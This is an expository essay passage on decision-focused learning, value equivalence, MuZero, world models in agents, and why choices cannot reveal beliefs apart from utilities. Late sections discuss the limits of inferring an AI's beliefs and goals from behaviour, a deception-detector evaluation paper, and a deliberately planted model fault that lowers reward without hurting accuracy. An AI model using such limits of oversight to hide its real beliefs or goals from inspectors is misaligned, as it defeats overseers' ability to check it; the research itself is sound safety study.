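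Joint training has an advantage when the model is too simple for the world it describes, a problem statisticians call misspecification. Lee and colleagues tested this by using linear models to predict the costs of 40 road segments on a grid, then choosing the path with the lowest predicted cost. They generated the true costs from polynomials, so the linear models fit worse as the degree increased. The table shows the extra cost of the chosen paths as a percentage of the lowest possible cost. The last column is their own method, which uses the filtered error.

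| Degree of the true cost curve | Squared error | SPO+ | Filtered error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| 4 | 1.97% | 0.76% | 0.77% |
| 6 | 6.56% | 2.28% | 2.14% |
| 8 | 15.43% | 4.40% | 4.25% |

There is little to gain from training on decisions at degree 2, but at degree 8 it removes more than two-thirds of the avoidable loss. The case is weaker on real data. When Lee and colleagues used the share prices of large American companies to choose investment portfolios, regret was 90.8% with squared-error training and 85.4% with their method, but their method's results varied by about 7 points between runs.

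Training a model on prediction error first and optimising afterwards can be the better choice if the model is nearly right. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) found that this approach leads to very bad decisions less often than joint training when the model is close to correct, but more often when the misspecification is large enough. Liu's explanation is that the decision loss discards information. For example, recorded travel times of 10 and 11 minutes show how fast each route is, but a record of the better choice shows only which was faster, so the model needs more data to learn the same thing.

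*Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) adds a case in which the planner guards against uncertain costs. It compares a model trained on the planner's actual, cautious decision rule with one trained on an ordinary rule and made cautious afterwards. In transport problems, the second model had the smaller prediction error, but the first model's decisions were as good or better. The difference was clearest in large problems with curved costs.

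### Accurate models that control badly

Researchers found a similar gap in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a world model from experience and uses it to plan for reward. Engineers usually train the model to give the highest possible probability to the state that came next. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that this training target differs from the agent's goal of getting reward, and named the problem objective mismatch.

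Researchers trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. On data from expert runs, models that predicted better generally led to more reward. On data covering the full range of possible states, there was no clear relationship between prediction accuracy and reward.

In a further test, the researchers altered only the last layer of one cart model's network, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that would reduce the reward without making the predictions worse. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's accuracy on its test data improved slightly. The planned movements were much the same except at one moment, when a small error sent the cart off course. Because the attack was deliberate, the test shows that a model with a good accuracy score can have a serious fault, but not how often this happens. As in other cases of model exploitation,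 though, a planner can find such faults without anyone planting them.

Lambert and colleagues addressed this by giving more weight in training to states near the best path. This helped when data were scarce, but the method requires knowing the best path beforehand. Models trained only on states very close to that path also did worse, because the cart doesn't stay exactly on it.

Plain prediction still has theoretical support. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that learning from single steps is optimal from a Bayesian point of view, because it keeps all the information that the model and the planner need. As with the two routes, the case for mixing beliefs with goals depends on the limits of real models.

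### Value equivalence

How wrong can a model be without affecting the plan? Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact answer. Many planners evaluate a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by repeating this calculation:

updated value of state s = expected value of [r + γ × v(next state)]

Here r is the immediate reward, v is the current estimate of how good each state is, and γ is a discount on the future. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and set of functions v if they produce the same updates for every combination of policy and function. A planner that uses only those policies and functions will reach the same results with either model.

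Suppose a side street leads half the time to a clear road, with 10 minutes to go, and half the time to a traffic jam, with 20 minutes to go. A model predicts that it always leads to a slow lane, with 15 minutes to go. If v is the number of minutes remaining, the true average and the model's average are both 15, so the two are value equivalent even though the model's prediction is wrong every time. If the driver has 12 minutes left at that point to catch her train, and v is 1 if she catches it and 0 if she misses it, the true average is 0.5 and the model's is 0, so the two are not value equivalent.

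Each additional goal leaves the model less room for such errors. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions, the probabilities of moving between states contain 180 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model has to be right for m policies and k functions, none of them redundant, the number that remain free is at most:

10 × (20 − mk)

With 2 policies, 5 functions leave at most 100 numbers free, while 10 functions leave none, so the only model left is the true one. A model fitted to enough different goals therefore describes the world as it is.

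They also prove that a model chosen for accurate predictions may fail to be value equivalent even when another model of the same size would be. In tests on simple tasks, including the balancing cart, they limited the models' capacity and compared the two kinds of training. Value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when the limits were tight.

### MuZero

MuZero is the best-known system built this way. DeepMind's Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it to play board games and video games without giving it the rules. It has three learned parts:

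- **Representation** turns what the agent has observed, such as a Go board, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
- **Dynamics** takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- **Prediction** takes a hidden state and estimates which moves are promising and how the game will end.

Before each move, a search uses these parts to try out many possible continuations. In training, engineers unroll the model five moves ahead and add up its errors in three quantities: the reward, the value (the expected outcome) and the policy (the moves a search would favour). The hidden state doesn't have to match the real board, or even contain enough information to reconstruct it.

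MuZero played chess and shogi as well as AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that was given the rules, and played Go slightly better. On 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times a human tester's, and it beat the previous best system on 42 of them. In Go, it planned as well as a program with a perfect model, even when it searched for about 100 times longer than it had in training.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this kind of model as a useful misspecification, which predicts value correctly even where it gets the full observations wrong. But the model may be reliable only for policies close to those it learned from. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, Jinke He (2023) found that MuZero's model is poor at evaluating policies it wasn't trained on, which limits how much planning can further improve MuZero's play. In practice, the learned policy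 offsets much of this weakness by steering the search towards moves for which the model is more accurate.

MuZero has a distinct dynamics network, which an engineer could in principle replace. But she couldn't use that network to answer a question such as "where will the knight be in three moves?" without training something else to decode the hidden state, and the hidden state might not contain the answer. If she wanted a program that played to lose, or to make the game last as long as possible, she would have to train new value and policy predictions and perhaps a new model as well.

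### When the goal changes

Most studies of decision-focused learning train and test on the same task. Lee and colleagues also tested on a different one. They trained models to find paths across the grid from one corner to another, then swapped the start and the destination for testing. Each road's cost still depended on the same features. Existing decision-focused methods did much worse after the swap, which suggests that they had learned good paths rather than the cost of each road. Lee and colleagues' own method held up better, but the model trained on squared error seemed the most robust, because it had learned about every road.

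Separation didn't always help, though. In another test the models had to choose which of 100 items to pack, and after training, Lee and colleagues reduced the space available. This time the squared-error model lost more than theirs did. Packing well depends on ranking the items correctly, and a ranking remains useful when there is less space. When they changed the rules for the investment portfolios, the squared-error model was again the most robust, but the differences between the methods were smaller.

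So a forecast fitted to one goal can work for another if both depend on the same comparisons. The driver could use forecast two to reach the station as fast as possible on any day when the bridge and tunnel are the only routes, but not to decide when to leave.

Engineers have tried to prepare forecasters for a range of tasks instead of one. At a seaport, each arriving ship changes the scheduling problem. *Decision-Focused Continual Learning for Seaport Power-Logistics Scheduling* (2025) notes that retraining a forecaster for the current task does nothing to preserve what earlier tasks required. Training on many tasks at once helps, but it requires knowing in advance roughly what those tasks will be. In *Online Decision-Focused Learning*, Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues (2025) developed two methods that keep adjusting as the objective and the data change, with the first mathematical guarantees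 for that setting. Such a forecaster can follow a changing goal, but its forecasts still depend on the goal.

Elmachtoub and Grigas mention a simpler compromise, which is to train on a weighted mixture of decision loss and squared error. In the driver's case, even a small weight on squared error would push 14 and 15 down towards 10 and 11, since lowering them doesn't affect the choice of route.

The choice of data is harder to undo. In Liu's version of the two-route problem, one route has a fixed cost and the other's cost depends on conditions. He recommends collecting data mainly where the two costs are nearly equal, because elsewhere the right choice is already obvious. This saves effort if the goal stays the same, but if the goal changes, the engineers may need observations that nobody made, and retraining on the old data won't supply them.

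### General agents contain world models

These methods all start with a component that engineers built as a model. Many agents have no such component and learn only which action to take in each situation. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if such an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its behaviour contains an accurate model of its surroundings.

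The theorem concerns a simplified world with a finite number of states, where the agent can see which state it is in and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent was built or trained.

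Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. An observer who sees only how the agent responds to different goals can then estimate P with an error of at most:

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.3, δ is 0.1 and n is 100, the error is at most 0.07. An agent whose success rate is only a tenth of the best possible (δ = 0.9) has a slightly lower limit, about 0.065, if it can manage goals of 1,000 steps.

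The observer finds P by offering the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a robot must push a sticky door 100 times, returning to the same spot after each push, and each push opens the door with probability 0.3. The observer lets the robot succeed either by having the door open at most r times or by having it open more than r times. When r is small, a perfect agent pursues "more than r". As the observer raises r, the agent switches to "at most r" when r reaches 30, the median number of openings, and its actions reveal the switch. The observer divides 30 by 100 and gets 0.3. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the estimate has some error.

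This works much like the coloured wheel that decision analysts use with experts, except that the observer also sets the goal, so there is no unknown utility to confuse with the belief.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. They varied how much experience the agent had, and as it learned to handle longer goals, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them, but the procedure still worked well on average. That is encouraging, but even this small world has 2,000 transition probabilities to check (20 × 5 × 20), and a real city has too many states to list.

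The result does not hold for short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at every goal it must achieve on its next step while its behaviour reveals nothing useful about the size of any transition probability. A robot that gets one attempt at opening either of two doors only needs to know which is more likely to open. It would choose the same door whether the chances were 0.3 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.8, just as the driver makes the same choice with 14 and 15 minutes as with 10 and 11.

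The theorem is also weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, with n at 100 and δ at 0.1, the permitted error is nearly 0.005, almost five times P. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions without having learned about an accident that happens once in a thousand attempts. The proof also doesn't cover worlds the agent sees only in part, and it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

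Both sides can use the theorem to support their approach. Engineers who train an agent only for goals don't have to add a world model, because the agent will acquire one if they train it for enough goals over long enough horizons. This agrees with Grimm and colleagues' result that adding goals leaves less room for a wrong model. But Richens and colleagues conclude that since learning a model is unavoidable, engineers may as well build one explicitly and get the benefits for planning and safety.

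People who want separation for the sake of oversight could extract predictions from an agent that has no separate model and use them to test whether its plans are safe. However, the extracted model is only a copy, so correcting it doesn't change the agent. If an inspector corrects the copy's estimate of the chance of the door opening from 0.5 to 0.3, the robot will go on acting as if the chance were 0.5 until the engineers retrain it.

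## The argument that choices cannot reveal beliefs apart from utilities

Richens and colleagues could infer a world model from an agent's actions because the observer set the agent's goals. An observer who also has to infer the goals faces an older problem, which is that a single decision, such as building a flood barrier, fits many combinations of probability and loss. Decision theorists have shown that observing more decisions doesn't solve this, because even a complete record of what an agent would choose for every possible bet fits almost any set of probabilities.

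### What the theorems promise

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage tried to derive both probabilities and utilities from choices alone. In his theory, an act assigns a consequence to each state of the world, such as winning $100 if it floods and nothing otherwise. The agent ranks all such acts, including ones nobody will ever offer. Savage listed axioms that a sensible ranking should satisfy. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. He proved that an agent who satisfies all the axioms ranks acts by expected utility, using exactly one set of probabilities and a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

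The probabilities come from choices between bets. Suppose each bet pays $100, and an agent would rather bet on a flood than on two coins both landing heads, but would rather bet on a die showing 1 or 2 than on a flood. Her probability of a flood is then between 1/4 and 1/3, and finer comparisons can narrow it to, say, 0.3. Savage assumed that the agent could divide the possible states into as many equally likely parts as necessary, so he didn't need coins or dice. In 1963 Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann simplified the proof by adding lotteries with known odds.

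Both theorems assume that $100 is worth the same to the agent in a flood as in a dry spring. One of Savage's axioms enforces part of this assumption by requiring the agent to rank consequences the same way in every state. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, give the example of someone who may want to carry an umbrella in the rain but not in the sun. That person violates the axiom, and an observer can detect the violation by offering them an umbrella in each kind of weather.

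Another axiom requires that the size of the prize not affect which event the agent would rather bet on. Karni and Schmeidler illustrate a violation with life insurance. Their decision-maker is indifferent to risk if he is alive but averse to it if he is dead, since his family may be less able to cope with a loss. When the prize is $100, he prefers a bet on one event in which he is alive (expected utility 5) to a bet on another in which he is dead (3.3). When the prize is $25, he prefers the second bet (1.67) to the first (1.25).

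But neither axiom rules out a state in which everything matters more. Someone who cares twice as much about every gain and loss when it floods still ranks prizes the same way whether or not it floods, and the size of the prize never changes which event she bets on.

### Rewriting the probabilities

This gap is enough to make the probabilities arbitrary. Let p be the agent's probability for a state and u her utility for what she gets in it. Replace p with any other positive probability q, and multiply the utility by p/q:

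p × u = q × (p/q × u)

If q also adds up to 1 across the states, it is a proper set of probabilities. Every term in the expected utility stays the same, so every choice does too. Here is how the rewriting works for the town with a flood probability of 0.3:

| | Original description | Rival description |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flood | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Utility of no barrier, flood | −100 | −60 |
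| Utility of no barrier, dry | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of barrier, flood | −20 | −12 |
| Utility of barrier, dry | −20 | −28 |
| Expected utility of no barrier | −30 | −30 |
| Expected utility of barrier | −20 | −20 |

In the rival description, the town thinks a flood is more likely, but is less bothered by paying for the barrier in a flood year than in a dry one. That is an odd attitude, but no bet could rule it out.

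New evidence doesn't settle which probabilities are the agent's beliefs either. Karni and Schmeidler note that two rival sets of probabilities, each updated by Bayes's rule, still differ but lead to the same preferences. After a high reading on the river gauge, the original probability rises from 0.3 to 0.63 and the rival from 0.5 to 0.8. On both descriptions, going without a barrier is now about 3.2 times as bad as paying for one.

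Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that an observer could assign the same probabilities to everyone who satisfies Savage's axioms and attribute all their differences to utility. Choices may not even reveal whether an agent assigns an event zero probability. An agent whose choices ignore what happens if a dam bursts may think a burst is impossible, or may think it likely and not care what she receives if it happens.

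An agent's choices reveal more about her utilities than about her beliefs. Within any state that affects her choices, every combination of beliefs and utilities that fits those choices gives the same ranking of prizes, the same relative gaps in utility between them and the same attitude to risk. We can therefore learn a good deal from her choices about what she would want in a flood, but almost nothing about how probable she thinks a flood is.

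### Dollars and yen

In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed that an analyst who assumes money is worth the same in every state can reach two different answers about the same person's beliefs.

Suppose tomorrow's exchange rate will be 100, 125 or 150 yen to the dollar. An agent thinks the three rates are equally likely, and her utility is proportional to the number of dollars she has. For each rate, she values a bet that pays $10 if that rate occurs at $3.33, so an analyst who pays out the bets in dollars records a probability of 1/3 for each.

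Another analyst offers her bets that pay 1,000 yen, which is worth $10, $8 or $6.67 at the three rates. A guaranteed 1,000 yen is therefore worth $8.22 to her on average. A bet that pays 1,000 yen only at the first rate is worth a third of $10, or $3.33. That is 40.54% of the guaranteed payment's value, so the analyst records a probability of 0.4054 for that rate.

| Yen per dollar | Value of 1,000 yen | Probability from dollar bets | Probability from yen bets |
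|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10.00 | 0.3333 | 0.4054 |
| 125 | $8.00 | 0.3333 | 0.3243 |
| 150 | $6.67 | 0.3333 | 0.2703 |

Each analyst has applied the theorem correctly and found a unique set of probabilities. One assumed that a dollar has constant value, and the other assumed that a yen does. They can't both be constant if the exchange rate varies, and the agent's ranking of bets doesn't show which one is. If she does all her shopping in Ohio, dollars are the sensible choice, but the analyst has to learn where she shops from something other than her bets. For someone who spends both currencies, there may be no obvious choice.

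Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane returned to the subject in *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions* (2011), which examines how the units of a loss affect the ranking of decisions. Suppose one decision loses 12 only at the first exchange rate, and another loses 13 only at the third. If the figures are in thousands of dollars, the agent should prefer the first decision. If they are in millions of yen, the losses convert to $120,000 and about $87,000, and she should prefer the second. So she can't choose between them from a table that lists losses without units.

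### Whether the true belief matters

Savage discussed the problem in letters with Aumann. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) reports that Savage conceded "the problem is serious" but was willing to accept it until something better came along. Tsakas adapts an example from those letters. A woman privately thinks her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering from his disease within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could enjoy it together. If each dollar would then be worth twice as much to her, her bets would imply that his probability of recovery is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%.

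Some theorists have replied that the true belief doesn't matter. On their view, probabilities are a convenient way to summarise choices, and two summaries that predict the same choices are equally good. Tsakas answers that people often want to know someone's beliefs for reasons other than predicting that person's choices. An investor who asks a property expert about future house prices wants to use the expert's probability in her own decision, not to predict whether the expert will buy a house.

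Using the wrong probability can be expensive. Suppose a neighbouring town adopts the rival probability of 0.5 but keeps its own utilities, under which a flood always costs 100. It will pay up to 50 for a barrier that is worth only 30.

Karni and Schmeidler use a convention to pick out a unique set of probabilities. They set the utility of one extra dollar, at the agent's current wealth, to the same value in every state. With these probabilities, a standard result in finance holds even for people whose utility depends on the state: a cautious investor will put at least a little money into a risky asset exactly when its expected return is higher than that of a safe one. But Karni and Schmeidler say that these probabilities may not be the investor's beliefs, and that they can change with her wealth.

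The hydrologist with a house by the river believed that the probability of a flood was 0.3, but he bet as if it were 0.42, which is the number this convention would assign him. If he inherited $189,000, that number would fall to 0.33 even though he had learned nothing new about the river, because a flood would then have less effect on the value of a dollar to him.

### Finding the belief with extra questions

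Several replies still rely on eliciting preferences, but not just preferences about ordinary bets. In 1983 Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed asking people what they would prefer if the states had specified probabilities. The 1990 paper on dollars and yen proves a similar theorem, using hypothetical acts in which a random device determines both the prize and the state. The theorem doesn't assume that any prize has the same value in every state.

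With the hydrologist, the method works like this:

1. **Measure the utilities.** The analyst asks him to imagine that a spinner decides whether there is a flood. With a 3/8 chance of a flood, he is indifferent between an extra dollar if it floods and an extra dollar if it doesn't. A dollar must therefore be worth 5/3 as much to him in a flood.
2. **Look at a real bet.** His ordinary bets suggest a flood probability of 0.417, or odds of 0.714 to 1.
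3. **Remove the effect of utility.** Dividing the odds by 5/3 gives 0.429 to 1, which is a probability of 0.3.

The mathematics is sound, but nobody can make a spinner cause a flood, so the first step relies on what the hydrologist says he would prefer. It also assumes that he would value money the same way after a flood caused by a spinner as after one caused by rain. A software agent may be easier to test, since engineers can put it in a simulated valley and set the chance of a flood themselves. They would still have to assume that its utilities were the same in the simulation as outside it.

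The economist Jacques Drèze proposed using cases where the agent can influence which state occurs. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains why this can work. Suppose the town can reduce the chance of a flood from 0.3 to 0.1 by laying sandbags, at no cost. The rival description multiplied the utilities by 0.6 in a flood and 1.4 in a dry spring. To keep every expected utility the same after the sandbags are down, it would need probabilities of 0.1/0.6 = 0.17 and 0.9/1.4 = 0.64. The rival description fails because these add up to 0.81 instead of 1.

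Baccelli proves that no rival description fits the agent's choices if she can produce enough different sets of probabilities. The proof assumes that influencing events does not itself lower her utility, and that any adjustment to her utilities is the same for every act. The first assumption often fails. In an example from Baccelli's later article, an act pays 49, 25 or 1, and the agent values it at 25. Her choices fit two accounts. She may have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 and value money in proportion to its amount, or she may have worked to raise the probability of winning 49 to 12/35, with the utility she lost through that effort changing how she values the money. Drèze's method is also awkward for a town that wants a disinterested forecaster, because it works only with someone who can make floods more or less likely.

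Baccelli also finds that choices can sometimes reveal beliefs when the agent doesn't maximise expected utility. For example, a cautious agent might consider several sets of probabilities and judge each act by the set that makes it look worst. Under similar assumptions, an observer may be able to recover all the sets, but the sets may reflect the agent's caution as well as her beliefs.

Tsakas's solution is to offer her bets on something else. Suppose the paralysed man is in a drug trial, with a 50% chance of getting a placebo. His wife thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering on the placebo and a 30% chance on the drug. The analyst offers her bets on whether he got the placebo, some of which count only if he recovers and others only if he doesn't. A dollar may be worth more to her if he recovers, but among the cases where he recovers, a dollar is worth the same whichever pill he took. The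 same is true among the cases where he doesn't. Her bets therefore reveal her true probabilities that he got the placebo, which are 0.25 if he recovers and 0.5625 if he doesn't.

The analyst knows that the overall chance of a placebo is 0.5, and can solve for r, her overall probability that he recovers in the trial:

0.5 = 0.25r + 0.5625(1 − r)

This gives r = 0.2. Her probability that he recovers on the placebo is then 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.1, the belief the analyst was looking for.

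If there is no trial, the analyst can use a diagnosis that has a 50% chance of coming from a charlatan. The method still assumes that once the wife knows her husband's condition, she doesn't care about the pill or the doctor, and her bets can't confirm this. The assumption would fail if the drug had unpleasant side effects. But the analyst can choose a side question that makes the assumption plausible, so this method is probably the most practical of the replies that rely on bets.

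### Beliefs that exist apart from choices

The statistician Morris DeGroot started from judgments about which events are more likely, without mentioning prizes. These judgments determine a unique set of probabilities if they are consistent and the agent can compare every event with the sectors of an ideal spinner. The hydrologist can judge a flood exactly as likely as the spinner landing on a sector covering 30% of the wheel, without considering his house.

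This works as mathematics, but an observer still has to find out the judgments. If she uses bets, the original problem returns. In the currency example, yen bets suggest that a rate of 100 is more likely than a rate of 150, while dollar bets suggest that they are equally likely. If she asks directly, she has to trust the answer. Baccelli quotes the decision theorist Robert Nau, who accepts that true probability only makes sense as a basic notion revealed by "unsubstantiated verbal reports". Such reports may be good evidence when a person is candid and has no stake in the event, but they are not evidence from choices alone.

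Philosophers who think that beliefs are real psychological states see no reason to restrict the evidence to choices. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg argue that Savage's theorem shows only that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility. They compare this to a cash machine, which can be represented as a bank clerk but isn't one. In another of their examples, Sherlock Holmes acquires Moriarty's beliefs and utilities but keeps his own preferences. The theorem would still wrongly assign him his old beliefs.

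They also point out that beliefs are connected to fear, anger, perception and memory as well as choices, so it would be arbitrary to treat choices as the only evidence of belief. And people often violate the theorem's axioms, so it doesn't apply to most of the people whose beliefs we want to know.

Elliott takes a similar position in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. On his view, multiplying every probability by 10 leaves the described psychology unchanged, like measuring a table in centimetres instead of metres. Replacing p with q and adjusting the utilities changes the psychology, because $100 has a single utility in the original description but different utilities in a flood and in a dry spring in the rival one, and no change of units can turn one description into the other. Elliott also treats beliefs and utilities as independent causes of preference, meaning that any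 set of beliefs could be combined with any set of utilities.

This explains how there can be a correct answer that choices don't reveal. It doesn't provide a way to find that answer, and it assumes that the agent really has separate states of belief and desire. The assumption is reasonable for people but less obviously true of a trained neural network.

### The Jeffrey–Bolker theory

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version of decision theory in which the probabilities are uncertain for a different reason, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved its main uniqueness result. The agent ranks propositions, such as "there is a flood", by how much she would welcome the news that they were true, instead of dividing the world into acts, states and consequences. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities.

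Let P be the probability of a proposition and D its desirability, on a scale where something certain to be true has a desirability of 0. The following changes leave every preference the same:

new probability = P × (1 + cD)

new desirability = D / (1 + cD)

The number c can take any value that keeps 1 + cD positive for every proposition. This example uses c = −0.08:

| Proposition | P | D | New probability | New desirability |
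|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 0.30 | −10 | 0.54 | −5.6 |
| Ordinary spring | 0.50 | 2 | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| Excellent harvest | 0.20 | 10 | 0.04 | 50 |
| Flood or excellent harvest | 0.50 | −2 | 0.58 | −1.7 |

The agent ranks the propositions in the same order both times, but she now thinks a flood is more likely than an ordinary spring. Unlike the rewriting of Savage's theory, this one doesn't give the same prize different utilities in different states. It is also more limited. In this example, c has to stay between −0.1 and 0.1, so an observer can rule out many sets of probabilities. If desirability had no upper or lower limit, c would have to be 0 and the probabilities would be unique. Meacham and Weisberg note that Jeffrey's theorem doesn't guarantee uniqueness in general. To remedy this, the philosopher James Joyce adds judgments about which propositions are more likely, much as DeGroot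 did.

### When the agent may plan badly

All these theories assume that the agent chooses sensibly given her beliefs and utilities. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption. They consider an AI that tries to learn what a person wants by watching her. The AI already knows how her environment works and what she would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. It has to explain her behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planning method that includes all her biases and mistakes.

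One can prove that any reward function fits a person's behaviour if the planning method is strange enough. For example, a town that builds a flood barrier may want to stay dry and plan well. It may also want to flood but always choose the action that least serves that goal, or it may want nothing and follow a fixed rule to build barriers. Without further assumptions, an AI trying to help the town couldn't tell whether to strengthen the barrier or knock it down.

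Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that this doesn't solve the problem:

- **Reversed explanations are about as simple.** Anyone with a program for the sensible explanation can reverse both the reward and the planning method by adding a few minus signs. The behaviour stays the same.
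- **Empty explanations are among the simplest.** Any explanation has to generate the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. An explanation that says "she wants to do exactly what she does" adds almost nothing to this minimum, whereas a sensible account also has to describe her real goals and biases.

The proof that any reward function can fit is short and doesn't depend on simplicity. The argument about simplicity is less secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann call its results "semi-formal". The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their results hold for any reasonable language, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

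This problem differs from the one in Savage's theory, where choices still reveal how the agent ranks prizes within each state. An observer who allows for any kind of irrationality cannot infer even that ranking. Mistaken beliefs make the problem worse because this framework treats them as part of the planning method. If a person doesn't build the flood barrier, she may not care about floods, may think they never happen, or may have meant to build it and forgotten.

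Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the AI can't learn from behaviour alone what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, so it needs assumptions about both. People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour usually assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This assumption can work well on specific tasks, but it goes wrong when people make the same mistake repeatedly.

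### Inferring an AI's beliefs

An observer who knows an AI's utility may still be unable to predict its choices, as with the medical AI that Bellot and colleagues describe. They calculate that, for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has changed, the AI's past behaviour is consistent with any advantage for one treatment between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. An observer could therefore rule out the extremes but not predict which treatment the AI would choose. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its decisions are fair or harmful.

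*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the usual situation, in which both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain. An observer can safely assume that a dog wants the food on the table and infer from its actions whether it thinks anyone is watching, but an AI's goal may be just as unclear as its belief. The paper adds that several descriptions may predict a system's behaviour equally well, and that there may be no fact about which is correct.

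An outsider who observes only an AI's choices can't determine its beliefs separately from its goals. The argument applies only to what can be inferred from choices, and an engineer can also inspect the system's internals. It doesn't rule out storing beliefs and goals in different parts of the system, or changing the goals without changing the beliefs.

Suppose one program contains the original description of the town and another the rival description. They always make the same choices, so no outsider can tell them apart. An engineer then changes the flood probability in both programs to 0.25. The first program compares an expected loss of 25 with a barrier costing 20, so it builds the barrier. The second compares an expected loss of 15 (0.25 × 60) with a barrier whose average cost is 24 (0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 28), so it doesn't. Both programs have structural separation, and changing only the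 probability exposes a difference that their earlier choices had not revealed.

The engineer can test independence in a similar way, by changing the losses and checking whether the stored probability moves. An outsider would find this much harder, because the flood program that raised its probability to 0.5 when the loss was 100 would pay as much for a barrier as one that kept the probability at 0.3 and counted the loss as 167. The outsider could therefore mistake a distorted forecast for a strong dislike of floods.

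Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find problems both with inferring an AI's goals from its behaviour and with looking for them in its internal states. A trained neural network's internal states don't come with labels such as "probability of flood", so researchers who look inside have to interpret them. Levine therefore asks mathematicians for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure whether an AI system has either.

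Developers can still try to make a system's beliefs independent of its goals through training. Scientist AI's consequence-invariance rule is one example, and an auditor can check it without inferring the system's beliefs from its choices.

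## The argument that weighing evidence requires values

Some philosophers argue that nobody can weigh evidence without deciding which mistakes would be worst. This is the argument from inductive risk, Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. If these philosophers are right, values have already shaped a forecasting program's probabilities, even if the program stores them separately from the losses it assigns to errors.

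### How sure is sure enough

Scientists have values that affect what they study, and their hopes sometimes bias their results. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought that neither fact made a strong case. A critic can answer that choosing a topic comes before the science begins, and that a scientist who lets her hopes bias a result is doing science badly. Rudner argued instead that values play a part in science done well:

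1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist therefore has to judge that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

We should want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

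Decision theory can put a number on "enough". Let p be the probability that a chemical is toxic, C₁ the cost of restricting it if it is harmless, and C₂ the cost of allowing it if it is toxic. Restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C₁, and allowing it has an expected cost of pC₂. An agency should treat the chemical as safe only if:

p < C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

| Product | Cost of wrongly rejecting it | Cost of wrongly accepting it | Accept if the probability of a fault is below |
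|---|---|---|---|
| Belt buckles | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Factory solvent | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Drug | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |

If each has a 5% probability of a fault, the buckles and the solvent pass but the drug fails. The town follows the same kind of rule when it builds its flood barrier only if the probability is above 0.2.

### Leaving acceptance to others

Richard Jeffrey agreed that the threshold for accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. But in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he argued that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all, because the same hypothesis matters to different people in different ways.

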